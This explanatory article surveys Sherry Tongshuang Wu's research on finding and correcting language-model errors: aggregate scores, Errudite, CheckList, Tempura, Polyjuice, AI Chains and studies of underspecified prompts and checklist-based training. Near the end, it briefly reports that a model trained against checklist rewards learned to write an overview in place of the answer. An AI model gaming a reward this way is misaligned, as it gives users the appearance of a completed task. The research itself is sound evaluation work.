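# Sherry Tongshuang Wu on human-centered evaluation and correction of language models

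## Why Wu separates accurate models from successful ones

Sherry Tongshuang Wu is a computer scientist who studies how people find and correct the mistakes of AI systems. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them, and natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests software that handles human language, such as translators and chatbots. She took her first degree at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and her doctorate, in 2022, at the University of Washington, where Jeffrey Heer and Daniel Weld advised her. She is now an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Kohlhaas (2026), in *Wu Receives Okawa Research Grant To Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, describes her broader subject there as how people can work effectively with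 imperfect AI systems. She was also discussing imperfect users by February 2026, when she appeared on the Augmented Mind Podcast.

Wu's best-known position is that a model can do well on the standard tests and still serve its users badly.

### What a score averages over

Developers usually compare language models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. When they train a model on labelled examples, they set some aside and test the model on those afterwards. Performance on this held-out data indicates whether the model has learned something that carries over to new examples of the same kind or has only memorized the ones it was trained on. The result is usually an aggregate score, such as accuracy averaged over the whole test set, and leaderboards rank models by that score.

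Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. The test set holds 1,000 messages, 800 from native speakers of English and 200 from people who learned English as adults. Model A gets 100 messages wrong, all of them from native speakers. Model B also gets 100 wrong, 20 from native speakers and 80 from second-language writers. The accuracy of each model is the average of its accuracy on the two groups, weighted by their size:

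- Model A: 0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 90%
- Model B: 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

The two models tie on a leaderboard. In a clinic where half the patients write in a second language, model A would be correct about 94% of the time and model B about 79%. Accuracy also gives equal weight to marking an urgent message as routine and marking a routine message as urgent, although the clinic would much rather have the second mistake.

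The arithmetic is correct, and the test set may be sound too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe held-out testing as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source as its training data. The contract does not cover particular groups of people or data from other sources. To learn how a model performs for a group, a tester has to think of a relevant feature, split the test set by it and compute the score for each part.

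### Sparse, biased and "prototypical" debugging

In her doctoral dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) distinguishes "accurate" models, which place high on leaderboards, from "successful" models, which can support real uses. Her examples of what users want beyond accuracy include a chatbot that does not answer certain kinds of question unfairly and a translator that does not give up on languages with little available text for the sake of perfect English. She also points to products that fell short after their makers had supposedly tested them at length. Swapping a word for its synonym could break commercial software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Twitter's image-cropping tool favored white people over black people in its previews.

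Wu argues that "this gap exists primarily because we are not considering human needs sufficiently" while developing models. She divides the failure into three kinds, according to what the people who find and fix a model's errors have to rely on.

Debugging with standard metrics alone is sparse because a single accuracy figure can't capture everything people expect of a model, such as that it be "right for the right reasons" and not raise its overall test score by doing worse on a small part of the test set. Developers also look at individual errors, but text is hard to filter by meaning, so they rarely look at more than a few examples at a time, and a few examples easily confirm what they already suspected. Wu gives experts tools for stating their expectations precisely and checking them on a large scale. The tools group similar examples and produce counterfactuals, which are copies of an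 input with one thing changed, so that experts can see whether the output changes. The clinic's developer could pull out every message from a second-language writer, compare error rates, then correct the grammar in those messages and see whether the model's answers improve. This work produced Errudite, a program for analyzing errors, and CheckList, a method for testing models one capability at a time.

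Wu acknowledges that this remedy can introduce bias. Debugging that relies only on experts' hunches is biased because experts overestimate some uses of a model and forget others. A developer who expects trouble with spelling will collect misspelled messages and may never think of the patients who understate their pain out of politeness. She also calls the data biased, because collecting and labelling examples leaves accidental regularities in them. A model can use these regularities to score well on a test set that shares them. She writes that such models "model the datasets but not the tasks."

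To counter both kinds of bias, Wu wants software that suggests what the expert has missed. Tempura, a tool from her internship at Apple, searches a collection of questions for recurring sentence patterns, so the developer does not have to guess which groups of questions it contains. Polyjuice generates varied counterfactual sentences. An expert who wants to teach a model about negation will think of changing "is great" to "is not great" but is likely to miss "could have been great," which reverses the sentiment without the word "not." ScatterShot, unfinished when Wu submitted her dissertation, looks for unfamiliar cases when someone teaches a large language model a task from about a dozen examples.

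The third term, "prototypical" debugging (the quotation marks are Wu's), refers to debugging that relies only on experts and stops at release. Wu contrasts it with "real-world" debugging. Even a carefully built model will make mistakes, and a person who can see a mistake but cannot correct it will find the product frustrating. End users cannot retrain the model and usually do not know how it works, so Wu changes how they interact with it. AI Chains, her main example, splits a request to a language model into steps whose intermediate results the user can inspect and change.

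Together, the tools cover the preparation of data, the evaluation of models and their use after release. They share a focus on data, which Wu considers the natural meeting point of people and models because people can read examples and models learn from them. Her thesis statement is that developers and end users with tools to "partition, perturb, and decompose" data can debug and correct models in a way that is more comprehensive, less biased, more transparent and easier to control. Partitioning means grouping examples, perturbing means making counterfactuals, and decomposing means splitting a task into steps.

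Wu acknowledges limits to her approach in her closing chapter. Counterfactual training examples gave uneven gains across datasets, and adding data can improve a model in one respect while harming it in another. For large language models, she writes, rigorously analyzing the training text is impractical, and any examples a developer adds are a negligible share of it. She also qualifies the distinction between experts and end users on which her approach depends. When a product goes wrong, ordinary users start testing it themselves, sometimes together, and their findings reach the developers mainly through support tickets or complaints on social media.

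### From practitioners to end users

An early, incomplete version of Wu's argument appears in *Principles and Interactive Tools for Evaluating and Improving the Behavior*, a May 2021 conference abstract outlining her planned thesis. It opens with the point that users expect more than accuracy and calls the usual ways of inspecting models "ad-hoc and biased." But it proposes to help practitioners, and mentions non-experts only in future work, as helpers in collecting data.

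Wu's abstract for a talk at NLP with Friends, an online seminar series, has the same emphasis. The talk was titled *Principles and Tools for Evaluating and Improving NLP Models* and subtitled "You think you understood your model, but you really didn't :)". Wu wrote that experts are responsible for protecting the end user's experience, but that they judge models from too little context and so may trust a model they should not, or fix the wrong thing. She presented grouping and counterfactuals as the building blocks of a better analysis, and said that tools built on them have to balance the expert's knowledge against properties of the language task. She later described this as the tension between sparse and biased debugging. In this abstract, end users have expectations of the model but do not debug it.

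While applying for faculty jobs, Wu gave a talk with the same title as her dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* (2022), at the University of Chicago on January 27, 2022. She also gave it at MIT, and Princeton Computer Science (2022) hosted her on March 22. She described more serious harms to these broader audiences, warning of hidden deficiencies that "amplify social biases or even cause fatal accidents." She also divided her work by who corrects the model, with experts doing so during development and end users after deployment. The abstract doesn't mention leaderboards or accuracy. In it, she asked how to "identify, improve, and cope with imperfect models" while still benefiting from them. The idea of coping is new, since it assumes that some errors will get past the experts whatever they do.

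These abstracts, written in the first person singular, are the best evidence of Wu's own views. She is the primary author of the research in her dissertation, but most of its chapters rest on papers with others, so she uses "we" in them. Errudite and Polyjuice were joint work with Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Weld and Heer. Tempura had four co-authors from her time at Apple, and AI Chains came from an internship at Google with Carrie Cai and Michael Terry. CheckList appears in her overview of the thesis but has no chapter, and Ribeiro is the first author of that paper. The experimental results belong to the teams, but Wu wrote the framing around these projects, including the distinction between accurate and successful models, the three diagnoses and the thesis statement, and it is fair to treat these as her own position. Ribeiro influenced both the framing and the results. In her acknowledgments,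 Wu calls him practically a "third advisor" and thanks him for being among the first to see her as "an NLP person with an HCI mindset."

### Does missing human input cause the gap?

Good evidence shows that models' scores don't always match their usefulness. Wu's explanation for this gap is a stronger claim, and the word "primarily" makes it stronger still. The gap alone cannot establish that explanation, because other causes would also produce it.

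D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data. Because the procedure selects by that score, its choice among these models is arbitrary. To see whether this matters in practice, the team tested production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and the prediction of risk from health records. They varied choices that leave the held-out score unchanged, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Then they ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. In every field, models with matching scores behaved differently. D'Amour and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the prediction problem fits the application well. A bad model therefore doesn't imply that anyone ignored the users, since the training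 procedure had no information to distinguish good models from bad ones.

They distinguish this from an older explanation, a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used. Their example is an image model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Every model that made the best use of that data would pick up the ink, whatever its seed, and would lose that clue on unmarked skin. Wu's account fits this case rather well, since a dermatologist who saw the training images might have objected to the ink. It fits the seed experiments less well, because although a dermatologist could help design a test that separates ten models with equal scores, the differences among those models were not caused by a failure to consult one.

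The two accounts are closer on the remedy. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should explicitly test for required behaviors wherever held-out scores do not guarantee them. A person has to specify those behaviors. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a study that deliberately trained models to match on familiar data and diverge on unfamiliar data, likewise concludes that underspecified problems need more information specific to the task. One of its examples is that adding rotated images to the training set may help a model recognize flowers but not traffic signs. An engineer can know this without meeting a user, however, and D'Amour and colleagues mention methods that instead seek the missing information by collecting data in several environments. These results therefore support Wu's view that scores need supplementing with knowledge from outside the test set, but give less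 support to the view that the missing knowledge is mainly about human needs.

Some of the gap may have causes other than developers overlooking human needs. A translation model may be poor in a language because little text exists in it, and its developers may be fully aware of the people it serves badly. Wu's explanation would also be true by definition if every way a model disappoints its users counted as a human need that developers failed to consider. It can be tested only if it concerns whom developers asked, what they wrote down as requirements and what they tested. Wu leaves part of the question of causes open in the closing chapter, where she asks how one can tell whether a set of errors comes from the data or from the model.

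The thesis statement is that people with the right tools can debug models better, which could be true wherever the errors come from. A user study can test this by comparing people with and without the tools. A good result would show that human input helps, but it wouldn't establish what caused the errors.

A test of the causal claim would have to change the human input and hold the rest fixed. Two groups of developers might build the same clinic software with the same data, type of model and amount of computing. One group would receive requirements gathered from patients and nurses. The other would get an equal amount of extra working time, so that effort alone could not explain a difference. Each group would train its model with many random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the seed alone can change behavior. The test would compare how well the software served real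 patients, using measures fixed in advance. If both groups' models had similar held-out scores but the first group's served patients better, missing input would be a cause of the gap. To justify "primarily," the input would have to close most of the gap in more than one kind of application.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, comes close to part of this design. It examines how a risk model changes when its developers build in what clinicians have learned from experience, at different degrees of underspecification. It checks whether predicted risk moves consistently in one direction as a single patient characteristic rises, with the other characteristics averaged out. A clinician may have good reason to distrust a model whose risk estimate rises, dips and rises again. The comparison isolates the effect of human knowledge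 on the model, which is necessary for testing Wu's explanation. But it doesn't show that a more sensible risk curve leaves patients better off, and one clinical model is not enough to establish a claim about language software in general.

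## How average scores hide systematic errors and how to find them

A benchmark score gives only the number of errors a model makes. In 2019 the usual next step was to read some of the wrong answers and sort them by apparent cause. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that had done this. Each had examined between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total, which may be too few to represent the rest. The categories were also loose, so two researchers could sort the same error differently. And researchers who read only wrong answers could not tell whether the model usually handled similar questions well.

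The Errudite program addresses these problems in turn. Developers define a group by a condition that a computer can check, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long" (a token is a word or a piece of one). They apply the condition to the whole dataset to get a data group, which contains every test example that meets the condition, whether the model got it right or wrong. Then they test the suspected cause with counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the examples. They write the conditions and the edits in Errudite's small query language.

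### Does BiDAF get distracted?

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by marking a span of text in a paragraph. The questions came from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles. One asks who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The paragraph names Murray Gold, who arranged it, and John Debney, who wrote an earlier arrangement, and BiDAF wrongly picks Debney. A natural explanation is that the model correctly answers "who" questions with a person but tends to pick the wrong one when the text names several. Four of the ten specialists in the team's user study independently suggested a version of this explanation.

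To check it, the team added conditions one at a time and measured how often BiDAF gave the exact answer:

| Questions included | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The true answer is a named entity, such as a person or a date | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains rival entities of the same type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer also has the right entity type | 88% |

Keeping only the completely wrong answers in the last group leaves 192 "distracted" errors, or 5.7% of all of BiDAF's errors. Someone who read only those would find 192 apparent confirmations of the hypothesis. But when the correct answers are counted too, BiDAF's accuracy with rivals present is almost the same as its accuracy on entity questions in general.

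The 88% accuracy means that roughly half of BiDAF's errors on questions with rivals have the right entity type. It doesn't measure resistance to distractors, although Wu and colleagues also cite it as a sign that BiDAF copes well with them. An exactly correct answer always has the right entity type, so the last condition removes only wrong answers and accuracy can't fall. Of every 100 questions with rivals, BiDAF gets 79 right and 21 wrong. For the 79 correct answers to make up 88% of the group, the condition must have removed about 10 of the wrong ones, leaving about 11.

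It is fairer to compare the 80% accuracy on all entity questions with the 79% on those that have rivals, but this can understate the effect because the first group includes the second. If half of the entity questions have rivals, accuracy on the rest is 81%, and if nine in ten do, it is 89%. Comparing questions that have rivals with questions that don't would avoid the problem.

For the counterfactual test, the team replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with a meaningless "#" in all 192 paragraphs. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 48% of cases. In 23% it selected the same span again, including the "#", so something other than the distractor probably caused the error. In the other 29% it chose another wrong answer, almost always a different entity of the same type. Distractors therefore seem to cause many of these errors, even though BiDAF gets most such questions right. The corrected answers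 are only about 2.7% of all its errors, so a developer might reasonably work on something else first.

The test probably overstates the role of distractors somewhat, because deleting a model's first choice will turn some wrong answers into correct ones, no matter why the model made that choice. Making the same edit where BiDAF's wrong answer had a different entity type from the correct one would show how often this happens.

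In the user study, ten people who had experience with such models used Errudite for 90 minutes. They first tried to reproduce error categories that BiDAF's creators had used when labelling 50 errors by hand. One category was imprecise boundaries, where the model marks slightly too much or too little text. Participants were very confident that they had captured it (4.8 out of 5), but their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One person allowed the answer to be up to two tokens off at either end, while another required a high overlap with the true answer. Writing a definition as a precise query lets others see such disagreements, though it cannot settle which definition is right.

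Participants then explored the model freely and reported about two findings each. They agreed strongly that Errudite made these findings easier to reach than existing methods, though nobody in the study worked without it. They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness but the rewrite rules, which generate counterfactuals, only 3.6. A few worried that an edit might have unintended side effects, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the rules take longer than one session to learn. This is a weakness because the rewrite rules are the part of Errudite that tests what causes errors.

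### Writing the missing tests

Errudite can only group examples that are already in the dataset, so it is of little help if the dataset has few sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." With CheckList, which Ribeiro led, developers write such examples themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea from software engineers, who test what a program does with given inputs without looking at its internal structure.

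CheckList is organized as a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, fairness, understanding the order of events and coping with typos. The columns are three types of test, which Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate with Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences. Google's model failed on 76.4% of them.
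- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba with Canada, changed the model's judgment 20.8% of the time.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the model's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

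Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so developers can run them on text that nobody has labelled.

The team also tested Microsoft's and Amazon's services. On sentences like the one about the plane, where the negation comes at the end, all three services failed at least 90% of the time. The research model BERT failed 84.8% of the cases in the same test, although it was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. So the average score for a group of data can also hide a weakness, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to the writer's opinion. But a failure rate on template sentences doesn't show how often real users will encounter the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList as a complement to benchmarks and warn that passing simple fairness tests does not make a model fair.

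They also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for its service. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, but thought of roughly 30 new tests. The researchers helped implement about 20 of these tests, which uncovered many previously unknown bugs.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with NLP experience tested a version of BERT that classified pairs of questions as duplicates or not. They had two hours, including instructions, and wrote only minimum functionality tests. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions and software for filling in templates.

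| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The short descriptions accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. The templates added little, even though they produced far more examples. The groups were small and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, although a new rater reached nearly the same totals. Because the study had a control group, it supports Wu's thesis about giving people better tools more strongly than the Errudite ratings do.

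### Groups that nobody suspected

Both methods still require someone to think of the group or the test, which leaves room for what Wu calls biased debugging. *BehaviorBox (2025)*, a newer method for comparing language models, is motivated by the same problem, that people often don't know in advance which groups matter.

Wu addressed this problem with Tempura, a program that takes questions people ask search engines and assistants and replaces words in them with more general forms (Wu, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2020). "How rich is Bill Gates" produces the pattern "how rich is PERSON," which also covers "how rich is Jeff Bezos," and the pattern "how ADJECTIVE is Bill Gates," which also covers "how old is Bill Gates." The broader pattern "how rich is NOUN" also covers "how rich is feta cheese."

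This creates far too many patterns to read, so Tempura selects some for an overview. For each pattern, it calculates the entropy of every possible move to a more specific or more general one. Entropy is high when the move would reveal several groups of similar size, which means the analyst would probably learn more from a neighboring pattern. Tempura therefore prefers patterns whose moves have low entropy and that cover many questions not yet in the overview. It needs about 1,000 patterns to cover three quarters of 10,000 questions. The selection doesn't take into account the developer's suspicions or the model's errors.

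A model had to sort questions into food, health, instructions or none of these. It was wrong on 46% of the 26 questions with the pattern "how can I VERB NOUN." Inconsistent labels were part of the problem. "How can I boil eggs" was labelled as instructions and "how can I cook salmon" as food, although both questions fit both categories. Eight Apple developers used Tempura on the same data for an hour and reported an average of 5.4 observations each. Of their 26 distinct observations, 14 were about the data and 12 were about the model.

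Tempura does not remove the bias completely. It needs well-formed questions and groups them by structure more than by meaning, so it would not group together the clinic's patients who understate their pain unless they phrased it similarly. Wu and colleagues suggest that combining it with Errudite could compensate for analysts' preconceptions, but their study had no comparison group, so it can't show that developers found problems they would otherwise have missed.

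### Testing newer models

Far more capable models have replaced BiDAF, BERT and the commercial services of 2019, so those failure rates are only of historical interest. Recent studies have run similar tests on models from 2025 and 2026, but not on the newest ones from late 2026.

Typos still make language models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) essentially ran CheckList's invariance test on four reasoning benchmarks, corrupting one word in ten. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with neighboring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. With its reasoning mode on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8%, respectively. Filler words such as "um" did little harm to the four smaller open-weight models in the study. Splitting the results by task shows that swapping letters lowered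 the accuracy of one of those models, Qwen3.5-9B, by about 28 percentage points on mathematics problems but only 7 on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Distractors now affect the best models much less, at least in logic puzzles. *QMFOL (2026)* reports that adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98.1% to 96.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 99.7% to 98.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell more, from 85.9% to 76.6%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point (2026)*, most of the open-weight models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and neither size nor reasoning training reliably predicted which would remain stable with more.

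A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They asked each question repeatedly, with and without the added words, and recorded the change in accuracy. Gains and losses cancel in an ordinary average, so they also averaged the absolute changes. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The average absolute change was 2.4 points after a correction for chance, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 10 points. For GPT-5.4, that tenth lost 26.2 points.

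This supports Wu's criticism of aggregate scores but also shows a limit of her remedy. The changes were essentially uncorrelated between models, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Grouping questions by their features could easily miss such errors. Developers would need to run an invariance test on each model and look at the results question by question.

Automation also lets researchers analyze many more errors than they once labelled by hand. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas (2026)* uses a language model to describe the problem behind each failure and group the descriptions into categories, across 83 models and 35 datasets. This overcomes the small samples that Errudite criticized. But the categories include only failures, so, as with BiDAF's 192 errors, a large category doesn't show that the model usually fails in similar cases.

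Another risk of searching through many groups is that some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong at random, and a program divides the questions into 1,000 separate groups of five. About 58 groups will have an error rate of 60% or more, even though no group is harder than the others.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a way to avoid mistaking chance differences between groups for systematic ones. They shuffle the group labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce, keep the groups whose actual difference is larger, and check those again on separate examples. They tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. They had deliberately made some questions harder by requiring more lookups. The error rate was 65% on the harder questions and 7.5%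 on the others, and the procedure confirmed the difference.

The procedure confirmed no groups in samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of tests this small, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. To detect a weakness of that size, developers would need a much larger test set or, as with CheckList, many new examples written for the group they suspect.

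## How people can correct a model, from training data to written requirements

A developer who has found a weakness in a model can try to correct it with more training data. If a model that judges opinions overlooks negation, the developer can add pairs such as "It is great for kids" and "It is not great for kids," labelled positive and negative. The sentences differ in one word, so only that word can explain the difference in labels. But writing such pairs is slow, at four to five minutes each in an earlier study that Wu cites, and people tend to think of the same few changes. *AutoCAD* (2022) notes that such a narrow range of edits can introduce new accidental patterns into the data.

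### Generating training examples

In Wu's 2021 program Polyjuice, a language model writes new versions of sentences and people label them. Her team further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs came from six existing collections, and the team found others by searching ordinary datasets for nearly identical sentences. Each training example contained the original sentence, a code for the kind of change, the new sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks.

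*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023), which uses Polyjuice, lists eight codes for types of change to a sentence, including negating it, changing a quantity, replacing a word and moving phrases around. A developer can supply only a sentence and let Polyjuice choose the change, or can also specify the code and where to put the blanks that Polyjuice fills in. For example, Polyjuice can change "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one" or "It is scary for kids."

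Polyjuice can't determine how a change affects the correct label, so crowdworkers checked whether each generated sentence was valid and labelled it. In Wu's summary, training on these sentences significantly improved models' generalization across three language tasks, with about 70% less annotation effort than writing counterfactuals by hand. On one sentiment dataset, SemEval, adding 2,000 counterfactuals helped at every size of training set, but on Amazon book reviews, too many appeared to do harm.

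Wu concedes that the gains are uneven and that added data may introduce new bias. For example, if most of the added sentences containing "not" are negative, a model may learn to treat the word as a sign of a bad review and misread "not bad at all." She suggests changing the training procedure so that it explicitly compares each counterfactual with its original. Polyjuice also has a more basic limit, as *TIGTEC* (2023) points out, because it has to learn from existing pairs of counterfactuals and many classification problems have none.

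Wu expected this kind of repair to do little for large language models. She wrote in 2022 that "any data augmentation becomes trivial at this scale." She still thought lightly tuning a model for a particular task was promising. People can also change a model's input instead of the model itself. ScatterShot, for example, helps them choose and correct the examples in a prompt.

### Correcting a model's work in progress

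AI Chains lets end users correct a model while they use it. Suppose a colleague has written blunt feedback on a talk by someone named Alex, who put too much text on his slides, had no clear structure and did not engage his audience. The user wants a friendlier version with concrete suggestions for each problem. When Wu's team asked for this in a single prompt, the model's paragraph was still impersonal and did not offer suggestions for all three problems. The chain divides the task into steps:

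1. The model splits the feedback into a list of separate problems.
2. For each problem, it suggests improvements, such as more images or questions for the audience.
3. It combines the problems and suggestions into a friendly paragraph.

Each step is a separate request to the same model, and the output of one becomes the input of the next. The user can edit the lists between steps. If the model suggests humor but Alex's talk is about layoffs, the user can delete the suggestion before the model writes the paragraph.

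Twenty employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists, tried the system. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with an ordinary prompt box. The task was either to rewrite the feedback or to make English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both interfaces used the same model and had default prompts that worked reasonably well. The team varied which interface people used first.

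| | Prompt box | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Transparency (out of 7) | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Help in thinking through the task (out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Result matched the goal (out of 7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 51% | 36% |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 41% | 77% |

Two raters who did not know which interface had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. People took slightly longer with the chain, 14.6 minutes versus 12.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. One participant tried to recreate the chain inside the prompt box and ended up with text so tangled that they were "very nervous to edit anything."

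The researchers had designed the chains, however, and at first asked participants not to change them. The study is therefore better evidence that dividing a task well helps than that end users can work out a good division themselves. When participants were free to change the chains at the end, 15 suggested a change and 11 got one working.

Some tasks are also hard to split into steps. If Alex fails to engage the audience and speaks too quietly, the problems may be related, and separate suggestions would miss the connection. Each step can lose information because the original feedback never reaches the final step. Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four lost track of how a change would affect the final result. In a small test on faulty charts, a chain identified the design error in all five cases but suggested a useful fix in only two.

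A current model could rewrite Alex's feedback in one step, so the advantage in quality has probably shrunk, but the user would still need a way to remove the humor.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A user who deletes the humor is enforcing a requirement that was not in the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi, Wu and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. They focus mainly on developers. Someone chatting with a model can try again after a poor answer, but a developer's prompt has to work for every customer who uses the product.

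To measure the problem, the researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. GPT-4o proposed candidates by drawing on existing prompts, brainstorming and analyzing errors, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt they then wrote stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the rest, with the selection rotated so that each requirement was stated equally often. A program or a language model checked the answers, and the language model's checks agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

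The three models tested often met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did better on format requirements (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travelers about the weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

A model can also stop meeting unstated requirements when it is updated. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce text that users could skim.

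But when the prompt stated every requirement, the models met a smaller share of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. At 85%, an answer misses nearly three of its 19 requirements on average. Yang and colleagues did not test newer models, which can probably follow longer lists.

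Yang and colleagues tried two automatic ways to improve these long prompts for Llama. One rewrites the prompt using the results of the requirement checks, and it raised average accuracy by 5.8 points. The other searches for the best subset of requirements to state, and it raised average accuracy by 3.8 points while making the prompts more than 40% shorter. The gains varied widely between tasks, and neither method improved the travel prompts by even one point. Shorter prompts also rely more on the model's default behavior, which the next update may change. The researchers therefore recommend testing every requirement after each update, whether or not the prompt states it.

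The study had no users, so it shows how models handle plausible requirements but not which omissions cause people trouble.

### Teaching people to state requirements

Automatic methods can only work with requirements that someone has identified. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Shen and colleagues, with Wu as last author, tested whether people can learn to identify and state requirements. They randomly assigned novices to one of two kinds of training and analyzed results from 30 of them, 15 in each group.

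Participants wrote prompts before and after 40 minutes of training, trying to reproduce existing applications from examples of how the applications behaved. The applications included a customized tic-tac-toe game and a travel adviser. One group watched a prompting tutorial and practiced with ChatGPT, while the other practiced only writing requirements. A chatbot gave this second group a hint when they missed a requirement, and they saw an expert's wording when they got one right. If they wrote a vague or incorrect requirement for the practice game, Tetris, the system could show them the resulting faulty game, such as one where pieces could move upward.

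The score averaged the share of an expert's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of desired features that appeared in the model's output. It rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the requirements group and by only 0.7 points in the other. Most of the first group's improvement came from omitting fewer requirements. Omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The quality of the requirements improved by 25.4 points, but the quality of the output improved by only 12.7.

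Rewriting the tutorial group's final prompts with an automatic tool did not make up the difference, as the group's gain was still only 7.3 points. The tool sometimes added common features, such as a message for a tied game, but in 51 opportunities it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a stronger model, the requirements group's gain grew to 23 points, against 2 for the tutorial group. Clear requirements were therefore more valuable with the more capable model, at least in this comparison.

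The trained group still scored only 41% on average, and the best score was 63%. The practice also closely resembled the test, and in both, people described an application that already existed. A nurse who wants software to help decide which patients' messages are urgent has no existing application to describe and must first work out what the software should do. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) examines how people's behavior affects what they gain from language models in data science, and what this means for teaching.

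### Turning an instruction into a checklist

Developers can also use written requirements to train the model itself. They often train with a reward model, which gives each answer a single quality score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaces that score with an instruction checklist, a list of yes-or-no requirements drawn from one user's instruction. These checklists differ from CheckList, whose tests a developer writes for a whole model.

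The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, four small models wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, read these answers and listed the ways an answer could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers added one item to every list, asking whether the answer was direct, relevant and suitable in tone. In early experiments without this item, the model being trained sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

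Suppose a clinic gives the instruction "Remind a patient of tomorrow's blood test in at most 30 words, and tell them not to eat for eight hours before it." The checklist might look like this, with invented weights and scores for two answers:

| Item | Weight | Answer A: long, mentions fasting | Answer B: short, omits fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say not to eat for eight hours before the test? | 100 | 96 | 4 |
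| Does it have at most 30 words? | 60 | 15 | 95 |
| Is it direct, relevant and suitable in tone? | 100 | 90 | 92 |

Qwen2.5-72B grades each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averages the grades. A program can count words exactly, so for the second item the system averages the model's grade with the program's score of either 0 or 100. Answer A is too long, so the program gives it 0. If the model's grade is 30, the answer gets 15 on that item.

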